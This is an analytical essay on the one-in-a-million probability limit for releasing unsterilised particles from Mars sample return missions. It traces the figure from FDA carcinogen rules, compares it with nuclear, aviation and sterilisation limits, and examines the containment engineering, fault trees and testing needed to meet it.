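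They also proposed JCVI-syn3.0 as a new reference for the smallest cell that can reproduce itself. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made this bacterium by stripping a genome down to 473 genes, so it replaces a guess about the minimum number of genes with a living example. But the 2012 group had found no clear link between the size of a genome and the size of a cell. *Carsonella ruddii*, a bacterium that lives inside insects, has one of the smallest genomes known, yet its cells can be more than 0.5 micrometres long. JCVI-syn3.0 is therefore better evidence of how few genes a cell needs than of how narrow a cell can be.

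The reviewers also proposed treating the threshold as a stand-in for the particles that could carry an organism, not only as the size of the organism. This returns to part of Rummel's original reasoning. The 2012 group thought that any microbes in the samples would most likely be attached to rock, which would make them less likely to escape. A microbe 0.2 micrometres wide that is stuck to a 5-micrometre grain of dust will drift, settle and hit a filter as a 5-micrometre particle does, so engineers who modelled only the bare microbe would get its movements wrong.

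A carrier can't be smaller than what it carries, so this gives no reason to lower the threshold. It mainly draws attention to larger particles, which can also protect organisms from sterilisation. Nagaraja and colleagues examined a plan to sterilise the outside of the sample container with ultraviolet light during the flight. Models predicted up to 36 milligrams of dust on its exposed surfaces, and the panel was concerned that microbes shaded by a grain could survive. It asked the engineers to work out how many microbes a dust particle might shield, and of what size.

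### What "not acceptable under any circumstance" can mean

The absolute wording for particles above 0.05 micrometres is hard to reconcile with the release limit. The limit covers all particles larger than 0.01 micrometres, so it allows a chance of just under one in a million that a 0.06-micrometre particle escapes, while the sentence about 0.05 micrometres appears to allow none.

If the sentence means a probability of exactly zero, no mission returning unsterilised samples could comply. A capsule that broke open would spill grains of every size, so engineers would have to prove that it could never break. Requiring that proof would amount to the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle, which the same group rejected.

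The sentence's position in the European Science Foundation's recommendation suggests a more workable meaning. It comes straight after the passage that lets a team ask for a larger size if 0.01 micrometres proves too difficult, so it can be read as a limit on how large a size the team can ask for. On this reading, a team could argue for a threshold of 0.03 micrometres, and would then have to show that the probability of releasing anything larger was below one in a million. It could not ask for 0.06 micrometres, regardless of cost or expert opinion.

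On this reading, engineers also couldn't knowingly leave open a path wide enough for larger particles, such as a vent with a coarse filter, even if they thought the risk was worth taking. They would still have to accept some chance of an accident.

Stoll calls 0.05 micrometres the "zero-release threshold", which makes the literal meaning harder to dismiss, but does not explain how a team could demonstrate zero release. The ECSS note allows an adjustment up to 0.05 micrometres and omits the words "not acceptable under any circumstance". A team working to the European standard therefore has to meet a probability and cannot request a size above 0.05 micrometres, but it does not have to demonstrate zero release.

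### Whether filters can stop particles this small

The literal reading matters most for filters, because no filter stops everything. In 2022 NASA published a draft environmental impact statement that proposed keeping the samples in a biosafety level 4 laboratory, the strictest class for work with dangerous microbes. Walker objected that such laboratories aren't designed to contain particles as small as the European limit requires. He made the technical case in a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, *So many serious mistakes in NASA's Environmental Impact Statement*. The best standard filters for fine particles in air, class ULPA 17, stop 99.999995% of particles, but he notes that the tests go down only to 0.12 micrometres. He found no research showing that any air filter catches every particle of 0.05 micrometres. He also says that NASA did not respond when he told it about the European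 study in May 2022.

Walker treats 0.05 micrometres as the European limit and suggests that a future review might lower it to 0.01. But the European Science Foundation had already made 0.01 micrometres its basic requirement, so the gap between the tests and the rule is wider than he thought.

But particles smaller than the test's 0.12-micrometre limit don't necessarily get through more easily. Bacteria in melted ice can pass a 0.1-micrometre filter because it works like a sieve. Air filters of this type are mats of fibres with gaps much wider than the particles. Large particles hit the fibres because they are too heavy to follow the air as it bends around them, and somewhat smaller ones touch the fibres in passing. The smallest particles follow the air closely, but collisions with air molecules make them wander into the fibres.

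The first two effects weaken as particles get smaller and the third gets stronger, so a filter performs worst at a size in between, usually 0.1 to 0.3 micrometres for ordinary glass-fibre filters. The European classification rates each high-efficiency filter at its own worst size. A test at 0.12 micrometres is probably close to the hardest for a ULPA 17 filter. The filter should catch a larger share of particles at 0.05 micrometres, and an even larger share at 0.01.

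Walker himself describes the effect of air molecules in filters made of extremely fine fibres, but does not draw this conclusion. The best result he found for air at this size was an experimental six-layer filter that removed 88% of particles, which is a poor guide to what a ULPA filter can do. There is still some reason for caution, because the particle size that is hardest to catch gets smaller as fibres get finer, and filters that rely on an electric charge can be weakest near 0.05 micrometres. A laboratory would therefore need measurements for the filters it planned to use.

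Walker is right that nobody can promise complete capture, but the one-in-a-million limit doesn't require it. A ULPA 17 filter lets through about 5 particles in 100 million. If N particles reach a single filter, the chance that at least one gets through is at most

N × 5 × 10⁻⁸

This stays within one in a million only if N is 20 or less, so one filter is not enough for a laboratory where people cut and grind rock. Two in a row, each working at its rated efficiency, would let through a fraction of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so up to 400 million particles could reach the first filter without exceeding the limit. These sums assume that both filters are intact. A tear, or a gap around the frame, would let through far more than the rating suggests, so the chance of an unnoticed fault probably matters more than how well an undamaged filter catches particles of 0.05 micrometres.

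## Where the one-in-a-million figure comes from and what it allows

The one-in-a-million limit comes from American rules about traces of drugs in meat, not from the properties of filters or microbes. Two good filters in a row could keep a laboratory within it.

### Cranberries, cattle and "no residue"

In 1958 the United States passed the Delaney Clause, which banned food additives that cause cancer. This was a problem for cattle farmers, who used diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes animals grow faster and can cause cancer. In 1962 Congress let farmers use such drugs as long as inspectors found "no residue" in the meat. Rodricks (2019), who was a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that as chemists learned to detect smaller traces, a drug that had passed one year could fail the next, although the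 meat was no different. The FDA needed a level of risk low enough to treat as zero.

A possible numerical definition of "safe" already existed, according to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991). Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, officials discovered a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries, and the health secretary's advice not to buy them nearly ruined the growers. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute how to decide what amounts of such substances were safe. In 1961 two of the institute's scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, published a method for calculating how many laboratory animals a safety test needs. The method required a definition of "safe", so for the sake of discussion they used a one in 100 million chance of developing cancer. Asked how he had chosen the figure, Mantel replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

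According to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of research notes that quotes the FDA's notices at length, the FDA proposed Mantel and Bryan's figure of one in 100 million in 1973, calling it "arbitrary but conservative". It changed the figure to one in a million in the final rule of 1977. The European Science Foundation wrongly traces one in a million to the 1973 notice, which proposed a limit a hundred times stricter.

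In 1979 the FDA explained why it had moved from one in 100 million to one in a million. It had concluded that the stricter figure restricted useful drugs without doing much for public health. It wanted the highest level of risk that would not significantly increase cancer in people, so that farmers could use the drugs. Outsiders had suggested figures from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA found it hard to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and chose one in a million as the more cautious figure.

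Kelly calls the figure "completely arbitrary", which is a little unfair. The FDA had reasons to want a small number and reasons not to go as low as one in 100 million, although the same reasons would have supported one in 100,000 almost as well. Kelly also writes that there was virtually no public debate, since the agency received only two comments on its proposal. But the FDA mentions "many comments" objecting to one in 100 million. Kelly and the FDA may be counting replies to different notices, but there was probably more debate than Kelly suggests.

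Kelly's more important complaint is that the figure changed meaning. The FDA described a one-in-a-million lifetime risk as "essentially zero", a level below which a regulator need not look further. Other agencies then used it as the highest risk they would accept. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile an hour is as good as stationary, and then making one mile an hour the speed limit. The FDA blurred the distinction too, and by 1979 was writing about an "acceptable risk level".

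Food law still uses the figure in its original sense. Under the current regulation, the FDA treats a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer in the test animals as no significant increase in the risk to people. In a 2002 notice, the FDA acknowledged that a laboratory can therefore detect a residue that legally counts as "no residue". Congress made a similar change for pesticides in 1996. According to Turner (2011), a lawyer, it replaced a ban on certain carcinogenic pesticides in processed food with a one-in-a-million risk limit for both raw and processed food.

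When Kelly telephoned government agencies, campaign groups and law firms to ask where the figure came from, nobody could produce a document. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning. Another, at a federal agency, said, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Kelly thought the figure did the most damage in hazardous waste clean-up, but the rules there did not require it. The 1990 plan for the Superfund clean-up programme named one in a million as a "point of departure" and accepted risks of up to one in 10,000. Kelly also cites a survey of 132 federal decisions, which found that regulators in practice accepted risks of about one in 10,000.

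Kelly objects that one in a million is too strict for waste sites, where meeting it costs billions of dollars and prevents few cancers. This objection doesn't show whether the figure is strict enough for a hazard that could spread across the world.

### How the figure reached Mars

The release limit entered Mars planning in June 1999, when Rummel sent his draft requirements from NASA headquarters to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He asked that the probability of a particle of the specified size escaping be below one in a million. The European Science Foundation gives two reasons for the choice. The public and governments already widely accepted this level, and it was strict enough to expose design and cost problems, which would help people weigh the risks of a sample return against its benefits.

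Neither argument shows that one in a million is safe. The appeal to public acceptance relies on the food and chemical rules, whose users, Kelly found, could not say where their number came from. It also applies a figure used for a small added risk of cancer to a possible global hazard, which people may not accept as readily. The point about design makes more sense, but it supports the figure only as a planning tool. Engineers need a demanding target before they can find out what meeting it would cost, and somebody should revisit that target once the costs are known.

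In 2012 the European Science Foundation revisited the one-in-a-million figure by comparing it with limits that regulators had set elsewhere. The group knew Kelly's paper and conceded that it was "almost impossible to find a justification" for the figure. It still kept the figure because one in a million had become the standard regulators expected of excellent risk management, including for consequences that are hard to estimate.

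The study group's January 2012 workshop on risk perception also recommended one in a million for every phase of the mission. Four of the eleven participants had ties to the study, which weakens this support: two sat on the study group, one was on the foundation's staff, and one worked for ESA, which had commissioned the study.

Another difference is that the foundation's version is stricter than the FDA's. The FDA wanted the highest risk that would still be insignificant, so that farmers could keep using the drugs. The foundation still applies best available technique to a mission that already meets the limit.

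### The same number in different units

A probability limit is incomplete without the event that it applies to and the period or activity over which someone counts it. The limits that the foundation collected differ in both respects:

| Field | Event | Counted over | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug residues in meat (US) | One person develops cancer | A lifetime | 10⁻⁶ |
| Cleaned-up waste sites (US) | One person develops cancer | A lifetime | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ |
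| General safety guidance (UK) | One person dies | A year | 10⁻⁶ |
| Critical surgical items | A living microbe remains on the item | An item | 10⁻⁶ |
| Large aircraft | One particular failure causes a catastrophe | A flight hour | 10⁻⁹ |
| Existing nuclear reactors | A large release of radioactivity | A reactor-year | 10⁻⁵ |
| Future nuclear reactors | A large release of radioactivity | A reactor-year | 10⁻⁶ |
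| Nuclear accidents (UK) | At least 100 people die | A year | 10⁻⁵, with an objective of 10⁻⁷ |
| Mars sample return (Europe) | An unsterilised particle escapes | A mission, for 100 years | 10⁻⁶ |

The difference between a year and a lifetime is easy to miss. Someone who faces a one-in-a-million chance of death every year for 70 years has a total chance of about 70 in a million:

70 × 10⁻⁶ = 7 × 10⁻⁵

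That is 70 times the lifetime figure for meat, and the outcome is death, while some people with cancer recover.

The limit for sterile medical items is the closest in form to the Mars limit. Manufacturers must keep the chance that a living microbe remains on an item below one in a million, whether or not the microbe could make anyone ill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admits that this choice was "strictly arbitrary" and not based on infections in patients. But if a hospital opened a million items, it would expect about one to carry a microbe, and that microbe would threaten one patient. Doctors know a good deal about infections, while nobody has that experience with Martian material.

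The aircraft figure comes from counting accidents. European regulators started from the historical record, in which serious accidents due to operations or the airframe happened about once in every million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, so the regulators decided that a new design should have no more than one such accident in ten million hours:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

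Engineers could check this total only by analysing every system in the aircraft together. To give each team a target of its own, the regulators assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. They divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure

Aviation's one in a million was a measurement of how often older aircraft crashed per hour of flight, though the foundation, looking back at this history, treats it as another case in which regulators settled on that number. The figure also depends on using an hour as the unit, since the same record gives one in 100,000 for a ten-hour flight.

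The Mars limit is much stricter than nuclear limits when risk is added up over a longer period. A future reactor that just met its target for 60 years would have a total chance of a large release of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, or 60 times what Europe allows a Mars mission over 100 years. A large release from a reactor is also, by definition, severe enough to call for emergency measures off the site, whereas a Martian particle may well do nothing. However, radioactivity decays and spreads thinner, while a microbe that found somewhere to live could multiply.

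Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has warned against copying limits between industries. It applies the general approach of its nuclear rules to other major hazards, but not precisely the same limits, because hazards differ and people find some easier to accept. The foundation's comparison shows that regulators are familiar with the one-in-a-million figure, but it gives less support to the idea that they agree on a level of protection, because they apply the figure to different events and over different periods.

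### Why the limit for protecting Mars is looser

COSPAR's panel has proposed a limit on the probability that Earth microbes will contaminate Mars. Cowing (2026), in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, reports that on 29 September 2026 the panel endorsed a limit of one in 10,000 per mission over 50 years, for teams that choose to model the risk instead of following the existing detailed rules. The proposal then went to COSPAR's Bureau for final approval.

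The one-in-10,000 limit is a hundred times looser than one in a million, partly because the stakes are lower. Contaminating Mars could ruin the search for life there and might harm any Martian organisms, but it would not endanger people on Earth.

The two limits also apply at different points. Every lander carries some microbes, so a limit of one in a million on releasing any microbe at Mars would rule out landing. The proposed limit for Mars therefore covers contamination, which depends on what the microbes do after they arrive. Biologists can study how microbes from Earth cope with Martian conditions, which gives a team data for its model. They have no comparable data for a Martian organism on Earth, and Europe's limit covers only the escape. If only one escape in a thousand led to contamination, the chance of contaminating Earth would be 100,000 times lower than the proposed figure for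 Mars, rather than 100 times lower.

### Testing the limit against the size of the loss

The limits for meat and waste sites apply to each person's risk of cancer. If a million people each run a one-in-a-million risk, about one of them gets cancer. A release from a Mars mission could in principle harm everyone at once, so the number of people at risk matters.

Let q be the share of the world's population that a release would kill on average. It is a harsher measure than h, the chance that a release causes any serious damage, because a release could damage an ecosystem and kill nobody. With 8.2 billion people and a mission that just meets the limit, the expected number of deaths is:

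8.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × q = 8,200q

If a release were certain to kill everyone, q would be 1 and the expected number of deaths would be 8,200. If a release had a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, or were certain to kill one person in a thousand, q would be 0.001 and the expected number would be 8.2. These figures are averages. In the first case, 999,999 missions out of a million would kill nobody and one would kill everyone.

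No agency would approve a research project that it expected to kill 8,200 people. A one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk from food would also give 8,200 cases among 8.2 billion people, so someone might argue that people already accept this risk. Each person's own risk is similar in size, but those cancers would be scattered across the population over decades, whereas in the worst case a release would kill everyone together and prevent all later generations from existing. The 8,200 figure leaves out those generations, and counting them would give a much larger number.

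Nobody can estimate q, so the calculation gives an upper limit of 8,200 expected deaths but doesn't show how far below that the actual figure is. A middling value such as 0.001 would give 8.2, but there is no more evidence for that value than for one a thousand times smaller.

It is still possible to work backwards, and ask how small q would have to be for the Mars limit to match the protection that regulators demand elsewhere. Britain's nuclear rules are useful here because they refer to accidents that kill many people. They set the risk of an accident with at least 100 deaths at no more than one in 100,000 a year, and aim for one in ten million. Counting each accident as exactly 100 deaths, the expected number is 0.001 a year at the limit and 0.00001 a year at the objective. An event that killed 8.2 billion people would have to be far less likely to give the same expected numbers:

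10⁻³ ÷ (8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ a year at the limit

10⁻⁵ ÷ (8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ a year at the objective

If all the risk from a Mars mission fell in a single year, the release limit would contribute a factor of 10⁻⁶, and q would have to be about one in eight million to match the nuclear limit and about one in 800 million to match the objective. The comparison is rough because real accidents could kill more than 100 people. It also weighs each death equally whatever the size of the disaster, though many people would want to be stricter about huge ones.

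Some biologists may believe that q is as small as one in eight million, because any microbes in the tubes would be adapted to a cold, dry planet and would have to spread worldwide and kill nearly everyone. But the advisers who reviewed the question described the danger as "low" or "very low", and neither phrase implies a probability that small. Anyone who approves a mission that just meets the limit is relying on a belief about q.

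Stoll's account of the 2025 review supports this reading. The reviewers advised that if scientists confirmed a sign of life on Mars before the samples came back, the agencies should immediately reconsider the probability framework and might need more containment and sterilisation. Such a discovery would change the likely harm from a broken seal but not the chance of a seal breaking, so the reviewers evidently thought one in a million was suitable partly because life in the samples seemed unlikely.

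### The collider debate

Physicists had a similar argument around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was starting up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Two groups calculated upper bounds on the chance of disaster from the fact that cosmic rays have caused violent collisions in nature for billions of years without destroying the Moon or filling the sky with exploding stars. One group's main bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Its most pessimistic bound, for a catastrophe that unfolded slowly, was 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 500,000.

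Both groups at first suggested that bounds of this size were enough by themselves to show that the experiments were safe. Critics objected that this ignored how much there was to lose. With about six billion people alive at the time, the two bounds allowed:

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120 expected deaths

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 12,000 expected deaths

The physicists did not believe that the collider would kill 120 people on average. A bound is only the most that the evidence allows, and they had theoretical reasons to think that a disaster was impossible. But if the bounds were meant to reassure people without relying on the theory, the critics were entitled to take them at face value. One group then published a revised paper in which it no longer tried to decide what bound would be acceptable, and acknowledged that the arguments behind its bounds could be wrong.

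The criticism partly applies to Mars. The European Science Foundation never claimed that its number was an acceptable risk, and the number limits the probability of an escape, whereas the physicists' bounds limited the probability of the catastrophe itself. It is a mistake to quote 8,200 expected deaths as an estimate for Mars. The physicists' critics avoided that mistake by calling their figures upper bounds.

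Once the number no longer settles the question, the remaining evidence is weaker for Mars than it was for the collider. The physicists could fall back on well-tested theories of matter, but planetary protection specialists have no such theory of Martian life. Martian meteorites serve roughly the same purpose as cosmic rays did in the collider debate, but they are weaker evidence because a rocket launch is gentler than the asteroid impacts that ejected them. The case for going ahead with a Mars mission therefore depends more on its numerical limit than the case for the collider did, although the limit can't support that case without an assumption about q.

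### What the public might accept

Rummel's letter relied on public acceptance of one in a million, and the European Science Foundation devoted a chapter to risk perception. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found predictable differences in how experts and the public judge risks. Experts' judgements tend to follow statistics on deaths. The public ranks hazards in a fairly sensible order, but its estimates fall within a narrower range, and it also cares about features of a hazard that a death rate doesn't measure.

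The foundation lists features that make a risk more worrying to people:

- they did not choose it, and no personal precaution gets them out of it
- it is unfamiliar or new
- it comes from human activity and not from nature
- it threatens a kind of death that people dread
- scientists understand it poorly
- responsible sources contradict one another about it

A Mars sample return has many of these features, and the contrast between natural and man-made risks is particularly sharp. Influenza pandemics have happened on average every 27 years, and an asteroid like the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 should hit an urban area about once in 100,000 years. A one-in-a-million chance of an escape that would probably do nothing looks negligible by comparison. But the foundation observes that regulators usually hold human activities to much tighter limits because people can choose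 not to carry them out.

It was nevertheless fairly optimistic. It argued that people's images of Martian life were vaguer and less negative than their images of nuclear power or toxic waste, and that NASA and ESA did not face the distrust that the nuclear industry faces in some countries. It cited no survey about Mars samples, so this was an educated guess based on studies of other technologies. It also predicted that arguments about fairness would be less prominent than when a company wants to build a risky plant near people's homes. That may be too hopeful, because a laboratory for Martian samples would also be a new facility near people's homes.

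If people squeeze their risk estimates into a narrow range, tightening the limit from one in a million to one in ten million would probably do little to reassure them. The research the foundation reviewed gives more weight to trust, fair sharing of risks and benefits, and whether people can see how officials reach their decisions. The workshop rejected the "trust me I am a scientist" approach and asked the agencies to list and explain what they did not know.

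The 2025 reviewers were less sure that past acceptance still held. According to Stoll, they called one in a million a "practical convention" and said that people's view of acceptable risk might be changing after recent pandemics and as the biosphere becomes more fragile. They recommended new studies to compare current attitudes with earlier findings and examine how trust in institutions affects support for planetary protection. They did not predict how opinion would change, and they advised keeping the current limit without waiting for the results.

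Such studies would have to make clear that the figure is the chance of an escape, because people asked about a "one-in-a-million risk" may think of a plague or their own death.

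## How engineers design for the limit and show that it is met

Engineers divide the one-in-a-million limit among the parts of the mission, since each adds to the chance that Martian dust reaches Earth. Few of the shares are public. *Earth Entry Requirements for Mars, Europa and Enceladus Sample Return Missions* (Venkatapathy, Gage and colleagues, 2016) quotes two from studies in 2003 and 2005. The probability of failure could be at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ for a capsule entering the atmosphere on the right course, and at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for its heat shield. *Dynamic Simulation Probabalistic Risk Assessment Model for an Enceladus Sample Return Mission* (Mattenberger, Mathias and Gee) takes another figure from the Mars studies, 10⁻⁷ for carrying the capsule to a laboratory and handling the samples there.

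If these figures belong to one budget, and the capsule's share includes the heat shield's, the capsule and the laboratory use half of it. The other 5 × 10⁻⁷ has to cover leaking seals, stray dust, navigation errors and the orbiter.

### Keeping Martian dust off the container

The cancelled NASA-ESA campaign had the most detailed design. *The Planetary Protection Strategy of Mars Sample Return's Earth Return Orbiter Mission* (Cataldo, Affentranger and colleagues, 2023) describes it as it stood that year. The container for the sealed tubes would be the first containment vessel. In Mars orbit, a robot would seal it inside a second vessel, within the capsule that would land on Earth.

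The samples were therefore well enclosed, but the dust on the outside of the container was a harder problem, and engineers changed their approach to it several times. Bar-Cohen, Badescu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample return containerization and planetary protection using brazing*, proposed joining the metal of an outer vessel around the container with molten filler. The heat would seal the vessel, sterilise the joint and separate the clean side from the dirty side in one operation. The magazine Aerospace America later reported that NASA had dropped this method for a "heated shrink-fit design". NASA (2022) still planned to heat the joint enough to destroy proteins in any dust caught there.

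By 2023 the engineers had replaced heat with ultraviolet light. Heat spreads inwards and could spoil the samples, while ultraviolet light stops at the surface. The lamps were also expected to weigh less. *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance* (Clement, 2025) presents the last version, in which the lander would keep the outside of the container clean from the start, breaking the chain of contact before the container reached orbit.

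Each change probably improved the design, but it also made some earlier evidence out of date, since a test of a brazed joint shows little about a shrink-fitted one.

The 2023 version still needed a clean zone on the orbiter. The container would enter a capture chamber, pass through the lamps and move into an assembly chamber that held the capsule. Engineers planned to keep gaps small and block straight paths between the chambers, so that any loose particle would have to bounce several times to get through. The orbiter would then discard the capture chamber, which would also reduce the mass carried home by about 240 kilograms.

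The engineers worked with particles of 0.05 micrometres or more, although Europe's basic requirement starts at 0.01 micrometres. Cataldo and colleagues give the 0.05 figure in a footnote but don't explain it.

### Sterilising the surfaces

*Biological safety in the context of backward planetary protection* (Craven, Winters and colleagues, 2021) describes how a NASA working group of specialists from industry, universities and government considered ways to kill unknown organisms. The group thought Martian life would most likely be based on carbon and water, or at least held together by the same kinds of chemical bond as life on Earth. It concluded that heat, chemicals, ultraviolet light and low-temperature plasma (an electrically charged gas) were all worth considering. The group reached this consensus through qualitative discussion, not experiments.

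According to a 2012 European Science Foundation report, heat is the most reliable sterilisation method and reaches the whole object, but many materials can't withstand it. Chemical gases, plasma and ultraviolet light work only on surfaces. At the time, ESA and NASA had approved only dry heat for sterilising spacecraft.

Sarli, Bowman and colleagues, in *NASA's Capture, Containment, and Return System*, describe the ultraviolet system. A robotic arm would move the container through two rings of 104 light-emitting diodes each, which would shine on it at least three times as strongly as the Sun does in the same wavelengths. The base would take 97 hours and the rest of the container 11 steps of 70 hours, and controllers on Earth would check each step before starting the next:

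97 + 11 × 70 = 867 hours, or about 36 days

The target was 375 watts per square metre and a total dose of 20 kilojoules. Sarli and colleagues don't say what area the dose applies to. The lamps would deliver 20 kilojoules per square metre in less than a minute, so a dose per square centimetre fits the planned hours much better.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory was still testing whether the lamps would work in a vacuum, at the right temperature and with dust present. NASA wanted an "overkill" dose, which is far more than the hardiest test organisms can survive. Specialists usually measure this in factors of ten. If some dose kills 90% of the microbes, a second equal dose should kill 90% of the survivors, and twelve doses should leave one in a trillion:

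surviving fraction = 10⁻¹²

The calculation assumes that the light reaches every microbe. Suppose a million microbes are on the container and dust grains completely shade ten of them. The formula predicts a millionth of a survivor, but about ten would survive, and leaving the lamps on longer would not help. Nagaraja and colleagues, who reviewed the plan, therefore wanted to know how many microbes a grain could shield, which can't be determined from a kill rate measured on a clean metal plate.

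### Getting the capsule to the ground intact

On the way to Earth, a speck of rock moving at several kilometres a second could damage the capsule's heat shield, which could let hot gas in during entry. The 2023 design therefore kept the capsule in a protective enclosure until shortly before arrival, leaving it exposed for only about three days.

Venkatapathy and colleagues report a 2013 assessment which found that orbital debris alone posed a risk greater than the heat shield's entire share of the risk budget. Keeping a debris shield on the capsule until it reached the atmosphere would help, but the shield would then have to separate without fail. A tougher heat shield was another option, and the later design used woven carbon infused with resin.

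Engineers can also release the capsule later to shorten its exposure to micrometeoroids and orbital debris, but this increases another risk because the orbiter has less time to get out of the way. *Mars Sample Return Earth Entry System Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Risk Uncertainty* describes the uncertainty in impact risk estimates as often hard to quantify.

The capsule would have no parachute, because parachutes need sensors, power and moving parts, all of which can fail. It would be a cone 1.2 to 1.4 metres across, shaped to settle with its heat shield forward, and it would hit the ground at about 145 kilometres an hour. Engineers planned to land it on a flat, dry lakebed at a military range in Utah, where tests and simulations indicated that the soil was soft enough for the containment vessels to survive. The impact would leave a dent about as wide as the capsule and throw soil up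 to 15 metres.

The heat of entry would also sterilise the outside of the capsule, provided that the coolest part of the surface, usually on the back, gets hot enough. In their Enceladus model, Mattenberger and colleagues required every point on the surface to reach at least 125°C, and also tried a stricter rule of 500°C for half a second. They assumed that a capsule that missed the soft ground would fail to contain its samples.

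That assumption is cautious, since a capsule that hits a road may stay sealed. Engineers generally count "containment not assured", which covers every case where they can't show that the seals held. The real chance of a release should be lower than this count, if they have listed all the cases.

### Steering away from Earth

For almost the whole journey, the orbiter was to follow a path that would miss Earth, so if it failed during that time it would fly past. About a week before arrival, it would steer onto a collision course, release the capsule and fire its engines again to move off that course. Cataldo and colleagues allowed at most six days on the collision course before release.

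The second engine firing matters as much as the first because the project assumed that the orbiter itself carried unsterilised Martian dust. Mattenberger and colleagues count a failure to steer away from Earth as a loss of containment. A later firing would put the orbiter on a path around the Sun that avoids Earth for at least 100 years.

ESA required that no single failure or operator error, and no combination of two independent ones, could stop the orbiter from releasing the capsule or steering away. The onboard computers would monitor for faults and could steer the orbiter away without instructions from the ground. Controllers also planned a backup control centre and two networks of ground stations.

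If engineers detected a fault before the orbiter released the capsule, the capsule would stay on the orbiter and never return to Earth. A National Academies committee recommended in 1997 that samples be sterilised in space or not returned if nobody could verify their containment on the way. This option is useful because it turns a possible escape of Martian material into a lost mission. It would not be triggered by a crack that no sensor can detect. It is also unavailable after separation, because the capsule has no engine to turn back.

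### How the probabilities combine

After designing the orbiter to tolerate two faults, ESA's team carried out a probabilistic risk assessment, which it planned to keep updating during the mission. In such an assessment, engineers usually start with the event they want to avoid and work back through everything that could cause it, producing a diagram called a fault tree.

If any one of several rare faults would cause a release, the probability of a release is very nearly the sum of their probabilities, so the shares of the budget have to sum to one in a million. If a release happens only when several barriers all fail, their failure probabilities multiply, as long as the failures are independent.

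Suppose a container has three seals, each of which fails once in 100 flights. If the failures have nothing to do with one another, the chance that all three fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

Three rather ordinary seals meet the limit. Now suppose that 5% of each seal's failures come from something that breaks all three, such as a bad batch of material or a very hard landing. The shared failures contribute:

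0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The independent failures contribute much less:

0.0095 × 0.0095 × 0.0095 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁷

The total probability of failure is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the limit. A fourth seal of the same kind would barely reduce it, because a fault shared by the other three would break the fourth too. To reduce the probability of a shared failure to a tenth of the limit, engineers would have to show that only one in 100,000 of a seal's failures was shared.

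The 5% is an illustration, but the Mars design had many possible common causes of failure. The same robot would place the container in the second vessel and tighten the lid, and both vessels would hit the ground together. Protection against two independent faults doesn't cover these cases.

Venkatapathy and colleagues quote joint ESA-NASA advice from 2013, in which Catharine Conley and Gerhard Kminek said that designers should account for common causes of failure by making backup systems different from one another as well as duplicating them. They also wanted Mars missions to exceed the standards for vehicles that carry people, because a failure could affect the general public.

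### What simulations can add

Some parts of a mission are hard to divide into separate faults. For example, heat from entry weakens the capsule's structure, making it more likely to break on landing. Mattenberger and colleagues therefore simulated whole missions many times, randomly varying the capsule's speed, mass, position and heating. They counted a loss of containment whenever a simulated capsule got too hot, failed to get hot enough on the outside or landed too far from its target.

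Their results depended heavily on their assumptions. In a mission where everything went to plan, the only remaining risk of release was the 10⁻⁷ they had assumed for transport and the laboratory. They also assumed that the heat shield would begin entry undamaged and would have no failure modes of its own. These simplifications were reasonable for an early study meant to find out which uncertainties mattered most, but a real mission would have to account for heat shield damage and failure.

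In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification and Reliability Assessment for Mars Sample Return*, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model to estimate the results of a computer simulation of the capsule under stress, and the uncertainty of each estimate. They found that meeting the goal of a 0.999999 probability of success was feasible.

The calculation of a very low failure rate depends on very unusual cases. A part fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Both vary, so engineers estimate how often the margin between them falls below zero. If the margin follows a bell curve, a failure rate of one in a million means that the average margin is about 4.75 standard deviations above zero. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the engineers thought, the average is only about 3.96 standard deviations above zero, and the failure rate is about 37 in a million. A 20% error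 in the standard deviation would be hard to notice in a few dozen tests. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it is hardest to check far from the average, where the failures are.

### Why testing can't show the number

It would be simpler to test the whole system and count the failures. If the chance of failure in each test is p, the chance of getting through n tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

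(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need three million tests without a failure, which would take more than 8,000 years at one test a day. Every test would also have to reproduce the launch, the years in space, the heat of entry and the landing.

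Engineers can reduce the number of tests by testing the parts separately. In the example with three seals, 300 tests of each without a failure would support a failure rate of about one in 100 per seal, and multiplying the three rates gives one in a million from 900 tests. But this assumes the seals fail independently. Tests on separate seals can't reveal a fault that all three share, and testing them together for that fault would again take millions of tests.

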